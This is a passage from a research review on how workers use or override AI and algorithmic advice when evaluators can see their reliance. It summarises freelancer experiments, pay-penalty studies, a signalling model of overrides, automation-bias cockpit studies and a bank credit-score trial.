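| 60% | +25 points | Switch | Keep |
| 80% | +5 points | Switch | Keep |
| 90% | −5 points | Keep | Keep |

The worker gives up 30 points, about a third of the value of one correct answer, by keeping the answers in the third and fourth rows. The worker keeps them anyway because making two fewer switches adds more to the evaluator's score.

In this model, an evaluator who admires reliance also reduces accuracy, because λ is then negative and the threshold rises above 85%. If it rose to 95%, the worker would switch on the last image as well, and drop an answer that was more likely to be right than the tool's. Accuracy is highest when the evaluator neither rewards nor penalises reliance. Employers who want staff to follow a tool more often could therefore correct underuse by praising agreement, but too much praise could cause overuse.

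The experiment fits the model's main prediction that reliance and accuracy fall together when workers expect a penalty. But the model also predicts that workers will first give up the switches that help them least, like those in the third and fourth rows, so the damage should be smaller than from random overrides. In the simulation, it was about the same, probably because workers' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right. Workers who felt 80% sure that a grey blur was a bear may have been right much less often than that.

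The model assumes the evaluator's penalty without explaining it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) offers an explanation in which everyone behaves rationally. In this theory, some workers can predict an outcome better than an algorithm, and only the workers know whether they can. The manager wants accurate forecasts, so skilled workers should use their own judgment and less skilled workers should follow the algorithm. But if they did, any override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out wrong, so less skilled workers would start overriding the algorithm too in order to look skilled.

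Weitzner shows that less skilled workers must override the algorithm at least some of the time, although this makes their forecasts worse. They do it more when the algorithm is less accurate, partly because overriding it then hurts them less. The theory suggests why workers might expect a penalty even from a manager who cares only about results, as the HR specialist in the Upwork experiment was supposed to. It does not match that experiment exactly, because none of the freelancers was better than the tool, though some may have believed they were.

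### Why reassurance did not help

If workers override AI advice to prove their ability, they should do it less when the evaluator already thinks well of them. Almog expected the reassurance about screening and past work to reduce the effect partly, but it did not. Compared with the private group, switching fell by 4.6 percentage points in the public group with reassurance and by 4.0 points in the other public group, and the gap between these two figures could easily be due to chance.

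Workers probably read the message, since the group that received the reassurance spent the longest on the page containing it. In a later questionnaire, workers often said the message had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. A manager who tells staff that their ability is not in doubt could unintentionally have the same effect.

However, this was a weak test of whether trust helps. The message was one sentence about people's records in other jobs, and a good record at data entry does not prove that someone can recognise a blurred oven. It also did not mention AI. A radiologist is in a very different position if her department head has seen her work for ten years and has told her that following the software is often sensible. Almog did not test a message saying that the evaluator approved of using the tool, which would have addressed the worry more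 directly.

### What workers feared their reliance would show

Heavy use of AI could suggest laziness, a lack of skill or a lack of confidence. To find out which of these worried workers, Almog used the public feedback that Upwork clients can leave on a freelancer's profile for later clients to read. After the last image, workers learned that they could choose one sentence to appear in their feedback, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. The choice could affect their future income, so they had more reason to take it seriously than an ordinary survey question.

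Workers in the public groups also learned that the feedback would show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. Comparing the groups' choices therefore shows which quality workers wanted to defend when clients might see them as heavy AI users.

| Sentence chosen | Private | Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Puts in strong effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Highly skilled at these tasks | 30.8% | 25.5% |
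| Confident in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share of workers choosing confidence more than doubled. Effort was still the most popular choice, perhaps because clients cannot watch remote workers and want to know that they work hard. The shift suggests that workers thought relying heavily on AI advice would make them look unsure of themselves, and that this worried them more than looking lazy or unskilled.

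The public groups read that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and that the chosen sentence could help, which may have exaggerated their worry. But the instructions did not single out confidence, so they do not easily explain why both of the other options were chosen less often. A questionnaire of 283 workers had similar results. They rated confidence as the least important of the three qualities to show employers in general, but the most important in work with AI.

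The line about AI use never appeared on anyone's profile. The university's ethics committee worried that it could harm workers, so Almog asked those in the public groups whether they wanted it removed, telling them that a single objection would remove it for everyone. About 30% objected. This may understate how many disliked the idea, since some could have relied on others to object. It still suggests that reactions varied widely and that many people did not mind future clients knowing how they compared with the average.

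### How the same workers rated other AI users

If workers were wrong about what evaluators want, an employer might solve the problem by correcting them. Almog tested this in the second job, which 135 people accepted. The 93 who had been in the public groups began by rating 20 real profiles of other returning workers. Each profile showed only the worker's accuracy and reliance on AI in the first job.

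The raters had a financial reason to choose accurate workers. The company would pair each rater with one of the people they had rated, with better odds for those they ranked higher. It would then pay the rater $0.25 for every image that person got right in the second job.

Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. For example, someone with 80% accuracy who switched on 50% of images would score about the same as someone with 70% accuracy who switched on 20%. Three additional switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance had a statistically detectable effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93 raters, and the effect was negative for 69 of them.

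Raters may have had a reason for the penalty besides prejudice. A score from 50 images is partly luck, and a rater might guess that someone who did well with few switches was better at judging the images and would do well again. But the second job offered the same tool, so someone who used it well should have kept that advantage too. A penalty large enough to cancel 10 points of accuracy would be justified only if reliance very strongly predicted poor results later.

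The raters had all worked in groups where the company chose to show their reliance to the evaluator. People tend to assume that an employer displays a number because it matters, so the raters may also have inferred from their own treatment that reliance mattered. The same assumption could have influenced their behaviour in the first job, despite the instruction that only expected accuracy counted. Staff may therefore treat agreement rates as a target even if their employer puts them on a dashboard "for information". Almog did not ask workers from the private group to rate anyone, so the raters cannot be compared with people whose reliance had never been shown.

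### When the evaluator's opinion had no effect on pay

Freelancers on Upwork had a financial reason to worry about the evaluator's opinion. An earlier experiment with the same task, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), removed that reason. It recruited 220 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They received $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct.

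Everyone had to join a one- or two-minute video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The researcher was a stranger they had no reason to expect to meet again, and nothing said on the call could change their pay.

Participants who expected a review changed their first answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for those who did not expect one. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. They gave up some of their chance of a bonus to look less dependent on the tool. Expecting a review did not reliably change the time they spent on first answers or the accuracy of those answers.

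Almog estimates that people replaced advice that was 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. The 25% may be too high, because the tool's 85% is an average over all images and it was probably right less often where people disagreed with it. If so, their own answers must also have been less accurate to produce the same loss.

Switching fell by 10% of its original rate on Prolific and by 14% on Upwork. The people, the platforms and the kind of exposure all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to money alone. Freelancers on Upwork expected a specialist to read an anonymous profile, while participants on Prolific expected to hear the result on camera. The Prolific experiment shows that people may avoid a tool's advice because of what someone will think of them, even if that person has no power over their career.

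This experiment also came closest to measuring stress. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review (38%) agreed that they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one (25%). The question was about the call, not the task, so the answers don't show whether people felt tense while classifying the images. Discomfort about a short call with a stranger is also much milder than the strain that occupational researchers study. People who strongly disliked video calls probably did not sign up, since the advertisement said the call was required.

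Participants also seemed to notice that they were holding back. Only 38 of those who expected a review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI's recommendations, compared with 55 of the others. Those who expected a review may have felt less autonomous, if they believed they would have chosen differently in private, or they may simply have known that they had used the tool less. Almog did not ask participants whether their choices felt like their own.

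The fall in switching was about 10 percentage points among participants who were not white and less than one point among white participants. Almog presents this difference as exploratory, and the groups were small. There was no such difference in the larger Upwork experiment, so there is little reason to expect the pattern to hold elsewhere.

### Which professionals the results might apply to

Freelancers may be unusually sensitive to this kind of record. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of how freelancers disclose their use of AI, argues that they have particular reasons to hide it, because client reviews and platform scores decide whether they get more work. It also cites research in which people judged novices more harshly than established professionals for work that seemed to come from AI. A judge with a secure post or a doctor with a licence may have less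 to fear from a poor impression. But judges and doctors could be more embarrassed to look unsure, because sound judgment is a central part of what they offer the public, whereas few people take pride in recognising a blurred clock.

The consequences of mistakes also differ. A wrong label on a photograph hurts nobody, and the freelancers did not have to justify any individual answer. A nurse who overrides a correct warning may have to explain it to a patient's family, which might make her follow the tool more often, even if she also worries about seeming to lack confidence. Neither experiment could produce this opposing pressure, and both lasted about half an hour, too short a time for anyone to learn from an evaluator's reactions.

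The record was also unusual, since many decision logs have no field for the professional's first answer. Without one, professionals who rely on the tool can say they agreed with it all along. But those who want to look independent can do so only by departing from the tool's answer, sometimes even when it matches their own first answer. This would reduce accuracy more than when first answers are recorded, and people might be less willing to do it.

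In both experiments, people reacted to what they thought an evaluator would admire. The HR specialist did not score anyone until all the work was finished, so the freelancers had to guess how they would be judged. They expected relying on the AI to count against them. But in some workplaces managers penalise staff for overriding the tool, and staff who know this have a reason to follow its advice even when they doubt it.

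## How managers and peers judge people who follow or override AI advice

The freelancers on Upwork expected an evaluator to mark them down for relying on AI advice. But in a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who overrode it. Other experiments have found lower pay and worse ratings for people who use AI at all. Both penalties can exist, partly because an evaluator's reaction depends on what sort of person they expect to override the tool. The experiments measured pay, ratings and choices, but not stress or felt autonomy.

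### A smaller bonus for a better decision

Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam used a simple diagnostic task in which a decision-maker either followed a model's recommendation or overrode it, and a manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers sometimes saw all the recommendations, sometimes one and sometimes none. A manager who sees no recommendations can't recognise an override, so this variation helps to separate a penalty for overriding from a penalty for bad results.

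Managers paid decision-makers less when they overrode the model, even when the override was the better decision, according to the abstract of a talk by Kremer in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024). The managers did this even though they knew that overrides tended to benefit them. Decision-makers responded by making too little use of what they knew about the task.

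Neither the abstract nor the press release gives the number of participants or the size of the penalty, and de Véricourt's CV, which has entries up to 2024, lists the study as work in progress. The experiment is therefore evidence that managers can punish useful overrides, but not of how heavily they do so. The press release also claims that decisions got worse with AI, whereas the abstract claims only that organisations gain less from the tool than they could.

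The researchers started from anecdotes about managers who press staff to follow an algorithm but still blame them if the result is bad. In their theory, people care about how money is shared and whether the procedure was fair. Such a manager might cut an employee's bonus for departing from the expected method, whatever the result. Employees could then use the tool to avoid blame as well as to make decisions.

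Research on blame gives this idea mixed support. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that participants in a laboratory experiment escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) argues that responsibility for harm may shift towards the human in the team.

### Penalties for using AI

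*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants, who consistently paid workers less for using AI. In most of the studies, participants imagined being an employer. In one, 303 people imagined hiring a designer to make a social media advertisement in about an hour. Half read that the designer had asked to use AI and that they, as the employer, had agreed. The table shows the results of this study and five others.

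| What participants decided | Worker used AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new designer | $33 | $47 |
| Payment to a designer they had worked with for four years | $40 | $53 |
| Optional bonus for a salaried designer | $16 | $31 |
| Share who would raise staff pay after productivity grew | 52% | 79% |
| Real bonus: $1 divided among four workers, two in each group | $0.35 | $0.65 |
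| Real bonus: up to $5 for one worker | $2.28 | $3.27 |

The real bonuses are the strongest evidence. Kim and colleagues chose four posts advertising a coffee maker, all of similar length and quality, and attached the information about AI use at random. Differences in the posts therefore can't explain why workers who supposedly used AI received less. In the last study in the table, in which 505 participants acted as managers, those workers received about 30% less.

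Neither a long working relationship nor a salaried job reduced the penalty. Similarly, reassuring the Upwork freelancers about their good records did not make them more willing to take the tool's advice.

In another study, participants offered a designer about $49 for working alone, $54 for working with another designer and $35 for working with AI, so they did not object to help in general. They seem to have offered less for work done with AI mainly because they thought the designer deserved less credit for it. Participants who gave less credit offered less money.

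A contract gave some protection against pay cuts. Kim and colleagues told some participants that a web designer had usually received a $100 bonus for extra tasks, and told others that the designer's contract specified the bonus. They attributed about $27 of the pay cut to the designer getting less credit when the bonus was customary, and $17 when it was in the contract. Doctors and judges on fixed salaries may therefore lose less money than freelancers, although colleagues can still think less of them.

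In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll report an experiment with 497 people, who expected others to see them as less competent, less diligent and lazier if they used a tool called "AI" than if they used one called a "dashboard". Another 1,203 people did judge employees who got help from AI more harshly on all three qualities than employees who got other help or none.

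In a third experiment, 1,746 people completed a hiring task with an incentive to choose well. Those who did not use AI were less likely to hire candidates who did. A professional's agreement rate might therefore make a worse impression on a department head who has never used the tool than on one who uses it every day.

Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Haiyang Yang and colleagues asked practising clinicians to rate a physician described in a short scenario. The clinicians rated the physician as less skilled for relying on generative AI as the main basis for a decision. Their ratings fell less if the physician used the AI to check a decision. A log could show which way a doctor used the AI only if it included the doctor's first judgment.

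Supervisors may also trust AI-assisted work less. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% when the employee had, although they did not base their decision on the quality of the work.

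Most of these experiments compared people who used AI with people who did not. In the bonus experiment, everyone received AI recommendations, and the managers reacted to what people did with them. The same manager could hold both attitudes. For example, a bank might pay its loan officers less after it buys a scoring tool, because the work now seems to deserve less credit, and also give lower ratings to any officer who overrides the scores. Using a chatbot to write an advertisement is also rather different from accepting a risk score that the employer provides.

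### What one override tells an evaluator

Even where everyone has the same tool, evaluators may disagree about whether an override is a good sign. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) helps explain why, using an economic model of people who want to appear capable. An agent receives private information about which action is best, and this information is more reliable if the agent is capable. The agent acts, and an evaluator then judges the agent's ability.

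If the evaluator sees only the result, the agent's best way to look able is to be right, so the agent uses their private information. If the evaluator also sees the action, the agent can also make a good impression by doing what able people usually do, and may ignore useful information that points the other way. Prat concludes that showing evaluators people's actions can do harm, even though showing them the results helps.

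In a decision log, the action is to follow or override the tool. Suppose half of all professionals are able, and these professionals override the tool in 15% of cases. The table covers 100 able and 100 less able professionals, each deciding one case, and varies how often the less able override the tool. The evaluator knows these rates but does not yet know whether any decision was right.

| | Less able override 30% | Less able override 5% |
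|---|---|---|
| Able people who override | 15 | 15 |
| Less able people who override | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that someone who overrides is able | 15 ÷ 45 = 33% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Chance that someone who agrees is able | 85 ÷ 155 = 55% | 85 ÷ 180 = 47% |

Before seeing the decision, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is able. One override lowers this chance to 33% if less able people override often, perhaps because they are careless or overconfident. An override raises it to 75% if less able people usually follow the tool's advice, perhaps because they can't tell when it is wrong. Able people behave the same way in both columns, so two reasonable evaluators who differ only in how they expect less able people to behave could draw opposite conclusions from the same override.

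The evaluator's assumption about less able colleagues may come from experience or be a guess. Evidence can justify some suspicion of overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. An evaluator who knew only the average would underrate the judges whose overrides were most useful.

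Both kinds of penalty could follow from the reasoning in the model, but the model doesn't prove that this reasoning caused them. The managers in the bonus experiment knew that overrides tended to help, so doubts about ability probably don't fully explain their penalties. Their sense of fair procedure, or a wish to have someone to blame, may have mattered more. Kim and colleagues' participants also reacted to how much credit a worker deserved, which is different from ability.

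### How professionals adjust to the evaluator's beliefs

Someone who expects an override to look bad will need a stronger reason to make one. Suppose a tool advises refusing a loan, but the loan officer knows about a new supply contract that the tool's advice does not reflect. Let *q* be the officer's confidence that the tool is wrong. Overriding is right with probability *q* and agreeing with probability 1 − *q*, so overriding changes the chance of a correct decision by 2*q* − 1. An officer who cared only about accuracy would override whenever *q* was above 50%.

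This officer also cares about the evaluator's opinion, and values a correct decision as much as a 50-percentage-point rise in the evaluator's belief that the officer is able. If less able officers override the AI in 30% of cases, overriding leaves that belief about 22 points lower than agreeing would. The officer therefore overrides only if 50 × (2*q* − 1) is more than 22, which requires confidence (*q*) above about 72%. An officer who is 65% sure that the contract makes the loan safe will refuse it, so the bank won't benefit from what the officer knows.

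If less able officers override only 5% of cases, an override leaves the belief about 28 points higher than agreement would. The officer will now override even when only 22% confident, and will sometimes reject good advice to look independent. This penalty or reward comes from what the evaluator believes about other people, whereas Almog's model of the freelancers simply assumes a penalty.

Over many cases, the incentive can become stronger. The next table shows the evaluator's belief after 20 separate cases, still without any results.

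| Overrides in 20 cases | Chance of being able if the less able override 30% | Chance of being able if the less able override 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 10% |
| 3 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 | 19% | 99% |

An able person would override the AI in an average of three out of 20 cases. But someone who never overrides makes a better impression than someone who does so three times if overrides look bad, and six overrides make a better impression than three if they look good. Ranking staff by agreement rate could therefore push even the best of them to act against their own good judgment.

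The record also becomes less informative as people adjust. Suppose able people cut their overrides from 15% to 5%, and less able people from 30% to 10%. An override still lowers the evaluator's belief that someone is able to 33%, so the pressure to avoid overriding remains. But an agreement now raises that belief only to 51%, instead of 55%. If everyone stops overriding, all the logs look the same and the evaluator learns nothing about who is able. In Prat's model, conformity similarly harms the evaluator because decisions get worse and the evaluator learns less about who makes good ones.

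When overriding AI advice impresses evaluators, less able people have a reason to do it more often, as Weitzner's theory predicts. If their override rate rose from 5% to 15%, matching the more able group's, an override would no longer be evidence of ability. The employer would see more overrides, many of them wrong, and could not use them to decide whom to promote.

### When the evaluator also sees results

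Once results are known, able professionals can show that an override was right. For example, if the tool is right in 85 of 100 cases, able professionals might override it in 15 cases and be right in 12, while less able professionals might override it in 30 and be right in nine.

| What the evaluator sees | Able, per 100 cases | Less able, per 100 cases | Chance that the person is able |
|---|---|---|---|
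| Followed the tool, decision right | 82 | 64 | 56% |
| Followed the tool, decision wrong | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Overrode the tool, decision right | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Overrode the tool, decision wrong | 3 | 21 | 12.5% |

A correct override now raises the evaluator's belief in the professional's ability from 50% to 57%, whereas an override with an unknown result would have lowered it to 33%. But a mistake made by overriding the tool hurts the professional's standing far more than one made by following it. The evaluator in this example is being fair, because most wrong overrides come from less able people. Still, a careful professional has a reason to prefer mistakes made by following the tool.

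The next table shows how these figures apply to an officer who cares only about the evaluator's opinion, if the evaluator continues to expect the rates in the table above.

| What the evaluator sees | Confidence the officer needs to override |
|---|---|
| The result only | 50% |
| The decision and the result | 65% |
| The decision always, the result in half of cases | 97% |
| The decision only | Would never override |

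At 65% confidence, overriding and agreeing both lead to an average belief of about 41%, so the officer has no reason to prefer either. An evaluator who sees only whether decisions were right gives the officer no reason to favour the tool's answer, and so gets the most accurate decisions. Most professionals also care about their borrowers, patients or defendants, which should bring all these thresholds closer to 50%.

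This comparison is a reason to keep agreement rates out of appraisals where good data on results exist. A bank could judge officers on repayments and use the override log only to improve the tool. However, judging people on results alone has drawbacks that the example leaves out. An officer with a few unlucky defaults may look incompetent, and an employer may need to review individual decisions to detect discrimination or fraud.

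### When results come late or never

In this example, if the evaluator learned the results of fewer than about 47% of cases, an officer who cared only about the evaluator's opinion would follow the tool even when certain that it was wrong. A small business may take years to default, but appraisals are annual, so the officer's overrides could affect this year's bonus before there was evidence that they were right.

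Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives the example of a judge who sets cash bail. Nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a new crime if released without it. Refused loans have the same problem, so a loan officer who overrides the tool can later point to repayment to justify an approval but has no such evidence for a refusal. An evaluator who distrusts unexplained overrides would therefore discourage refusals more than approvals, unless defaults attract so much blame that officers avoid approvals anyway.

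The bail study's proposed solution is to decide at random which cases come with AI recommendations. Comparing cases with and without them can show whether giving people recommendations improves their decisions overall. A manager can't use this comparison to judge whether a particular override was right, so it is more useful for assessing the tool than for setting someone's bonus.

Professionals also can't always find out whether a machine was right after they override it, according to research by de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan described in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*. When they can't, their trust in the machine stays the same, and they may keep overriding it without learning when they should. Employers would not solve this by discouraging every override, because staff also need to learn where their own judgment is better.

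When the results of a decision aren't known, an evaluator can look at who made it and why. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to estimate which recommendations each clinician can reliably assess. In its example, a tool recommends a drug (an SGLT2 inhibitor). An experienced doctor accepts after checking the patient's kidney function and potassium, while a less experienced one accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A third overrides the recommendation, which the paper treats as a sign of the limits of that clinician's skill, not as evidence against the drug.

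In the same proposal's hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary care doctors override the recommendation because they are unsure how to manage the drug. Software that treated every override as evidence against the drug would wrongly stop recommending it. But doctors who knew the system was also rating their skill would have a new reason to accept the recommendation, so their overrides would be a less reliable guide to where they needed training.

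Employers could instead pay people for using their judgment where it is most likely to help. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the expected value of human judgment reduced overreliance on AI and improved decisions overall. Uniform bonuses encouraged gaming and harmed performance. Even the targeted bonuses could lead people to reject advice when the AI was clearly better. They also require reliable estimates of where people add value, which are hard to get for decisions such as refusing a loan, where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

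## Whether accountability raises effort in simulated cockpits and loan committees

People sometimes work harder on a decision because they will have to answer for it. In a simulated flight task, students held accountable for their accuracy missed fewer problems and followed less bad advice from an automated aid. At a Colombian bank, loan committees settled more applications when they knew a credit score was about to appear. But professional pilots did no better when researchers made them accountable. These studies measured errors, decisions and time, and provide very little evidence about stress.

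### When an audience makes people think

In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to think hard and question their own views if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they do not know. It also helps if this person is well informed, cares about accuracy and how people reach their decisions, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

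The audience's views matter because people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to, as Tetlock assumed in *Accountability* (1985). A loan officer who knows that her manager trusts the scoring tool can win the manager's approval by agreeing with the score, without studying the file. If she doesn't know what the manager thinks, she has to prepare for objections to either decision, such as why she would approve someone with two late payments or refuse a business with a signed contract. Working out the answers may show her that her first idea was wrong.

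Accountability tends to make people defensive once they have committed to a decision. A loan officer who learns on Friday that she must explain Monday's override has a reason to look for arguments in its favour and ignore those against it. Software that asks doctors for a reason only after they have overridden an alert could therefore improve their excuses but not their decisions.

*Do the Right Thing* reports some evidence of conformity among advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

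Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that the best condition in the review is unrealistic because most people know their audience, such as a manager or voters. Most people do know who their audience is, but a loan officer can know her manager well and still not know which answer the manager would prefer in a particular case.

According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability reduces errors caused by inattention when people already have the information they need to do better. It does little for people who lack the necessary knowledge, and it can make decisions worse if the wrong option is the easiest to justify, as following an AI tool may be. Lerner (2003) builds on these distinctions to explain when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or increases it. The freelancers who looked longer at blurred photographs without becoming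 more accurate fit this framework, since the photographs contained little more useful information.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

In the flight task, by contrast, people could always find the right answer by checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

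The aid was wrong on 12 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses, 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
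| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |

The aid improved overall performance, but in the 12 events where it was wrong, students who had it responded correctly to fewer than half, while students without it handled nearly all of them correctly. Students with the aid estimated that about 18% of its instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones, so too much trust doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

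In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduced errors in a simulated cockpit. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to announce. They were also less likely to follow an instruction from the aid that other instruments contradicted. Those instruments were always right, so a quick look was enough to show that the aid was wrong, and a little more attention could prevent an error. Radiologists rarely have such a reliable way to check an AI tool's reading of a scan.

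The students were not held accountable for agreeing with the aid. If the researchers had judged them by how often they agreed with it, a student would have had to follow all six wrong instructions to get a perfect score.

### Professional pilots

An earlier experiment with professionals did not show the effect found in students. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes airline pilots who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable and found no significant difference in performance between them and the others.

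Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main result, and it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

Pilots already answer to their airline, the regulator and their passengers, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. An instruction may have mattered more to students who were taking part for course credit and otherwise had little reason to care about a simulated aircraft. A decision log could likewise add little in a hospital where senior doctors already discuss difficult cases with their juniors.

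### Later tests

Both cockpit studies are more than 25 years old, and the students' aid was a simple set of prompts. In a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. This fits the earlier finding that accountable students made fewer errors with an automated aid. It also suggests that accountability may help more when the aid is less reliable, although the participants were again students in a simulation.

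An experiment with a simulated AI hiring tool had a less encouraging result. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose suitable job applicants using a dashboard that displayed an AI system's recommendations. Some received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision.

The warning about errors led people to check the applicants' information more thoroughly, and more checking was associated with better choices. Telling people that they were responsible did not increase checking, although the researchers had expected it to. This may be because a recruiter can be responsible for a decision without being accountable for it, that is, without expecting to explain it to anyone. Only adding a line to the screen that says "the final decision is yours" is therefore unlikely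 to make recruiters much more careful.

### A credit score that arrives after the decision

The best evidence from a real workplace is a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, reported in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015). The bank's customers rarely have audited accounts, so loan officers visit them to collect information. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal.

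The officer then takes the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve the loan, usually after changing the amount, or reject it. If it can't decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information. Both options take up the bank's time. But members' bonuses depended on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, whoever had approved them, so members could refer a hard case to the regional manager and still be paid for the loan.

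The bank had commissioned a statistical score of each applicant's default risk. The score used only information that the officers already collected, and members' pay did not depend on the score. Over four months in eight branches, a research assistant sat in on the meetings and used a computer to assign each application at random to one of three procedures. The officer had finished collecting information by then, so the assignment could not affect how carefully the officer collected it.

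In the first procedure, the committee decided without a score, as usual. In the second, it saw the score from the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change that decision. The members knew from the start of the discussion which procedure applied.

The provisional decision helps distinguish two ways a score might help. The score could tell the committee something new or save it from weighing up the file. If so, the committee would wait for the score, and its provisional decisions would be careless and often change. Alternatively, knowing the score is coming could push members to use information they already have. For example, a loan officer may hesitate to praise a friend's business if the branch manager is about to see a poor score. In that case, the committee would settle more applications before anyone has seen the score.

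| Result | No score | Score from the start | Score after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Settled by the committee | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Minutes per application | 4.68 | 5.13 | 5.43 |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimated that scores raised the share of applications that committees decided by 4.6 percentage points, which cut undecided cases by about 42%. Committees also spent 0.76 minutes (about 16%) longer on each application. Over 100 applications, that is 76 more minutes of meeting time and four or five more decisions. With three or four people in the room, each extra decision took about an hour of additional staff time.

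Under the third procedure, the committee settled 3.9 percentage points more applications at the provisional stage, before seeing the score, than committees without a score did. The gap rose to 5.2 points after members saw the score. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came while members had the same information about the borrower as committees without a score. Members almost never reversed a provisional decision.

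Committees seem to have spent the extra time on difficult cases. Scores made little difference to the quickest quarter of discussions but lengthened the typical discussion and the longer ones. The extra time and extra decisions were concentrated among larger loan requests, which committees found harder to settle. This makes it less likely that the scores merely distracted members or that members spent longer to look diligent.

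### How good the committees' extra decisions were

Neither loan size nor the default rate changed reliably in the trial, and committees rejected slightly more applications, although rejections remained rare. These results matter because more decisions would be no benefit if committees approved loans carelessly to avoid looking indecisive.

Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that did not use scores. The share of loans that defaulted was 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, but a difference this large could arise by chance 5 to 10% of the time. There was stronger evidence that returns varied less from loan to loan. The number of loans and the total amount lent did not change. These results suggest that committees did not simply follow the score and ignore what officers had learned on their visits.

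Committees also used more of their discretion. The share of applications they referred to the regional manager fell by 2.3 percentage points from a starting rate of 4.8%, although the bank's rules about who could approve a loan had not changed. A tool can therefore lead professionals to decide more cases themselves, even when their manager can compare their judgment with the tool's output. Paravisini and Schoar did not ask members whether they felt more or less free.

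### Other explanations for the bank's result

The trial shows that something changed before the score appeared, but it doesn't prove that accountability was the cause. Paravisini and Schoar could not identify the exact mechanism. Members may have worried about looking like poor judges of credit, or felt safer making a hard decision because they expected to be able to put part of the blame on the score if the loan went bad. That expectation could lead to worse decisions in a bank with a worse tool.

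Asking for a provisional decision may itself have had an effect. Committees without a score made a single, final decision, while those under the third procedure knew they could still change their first one, which may have made it easier to reach. A fourth group that made a provisional decision without expecting a score would have shown how much this mattered. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since committees that saw the score from the start also settled more applications, and those that made provisional decisions hardly ever changed them.

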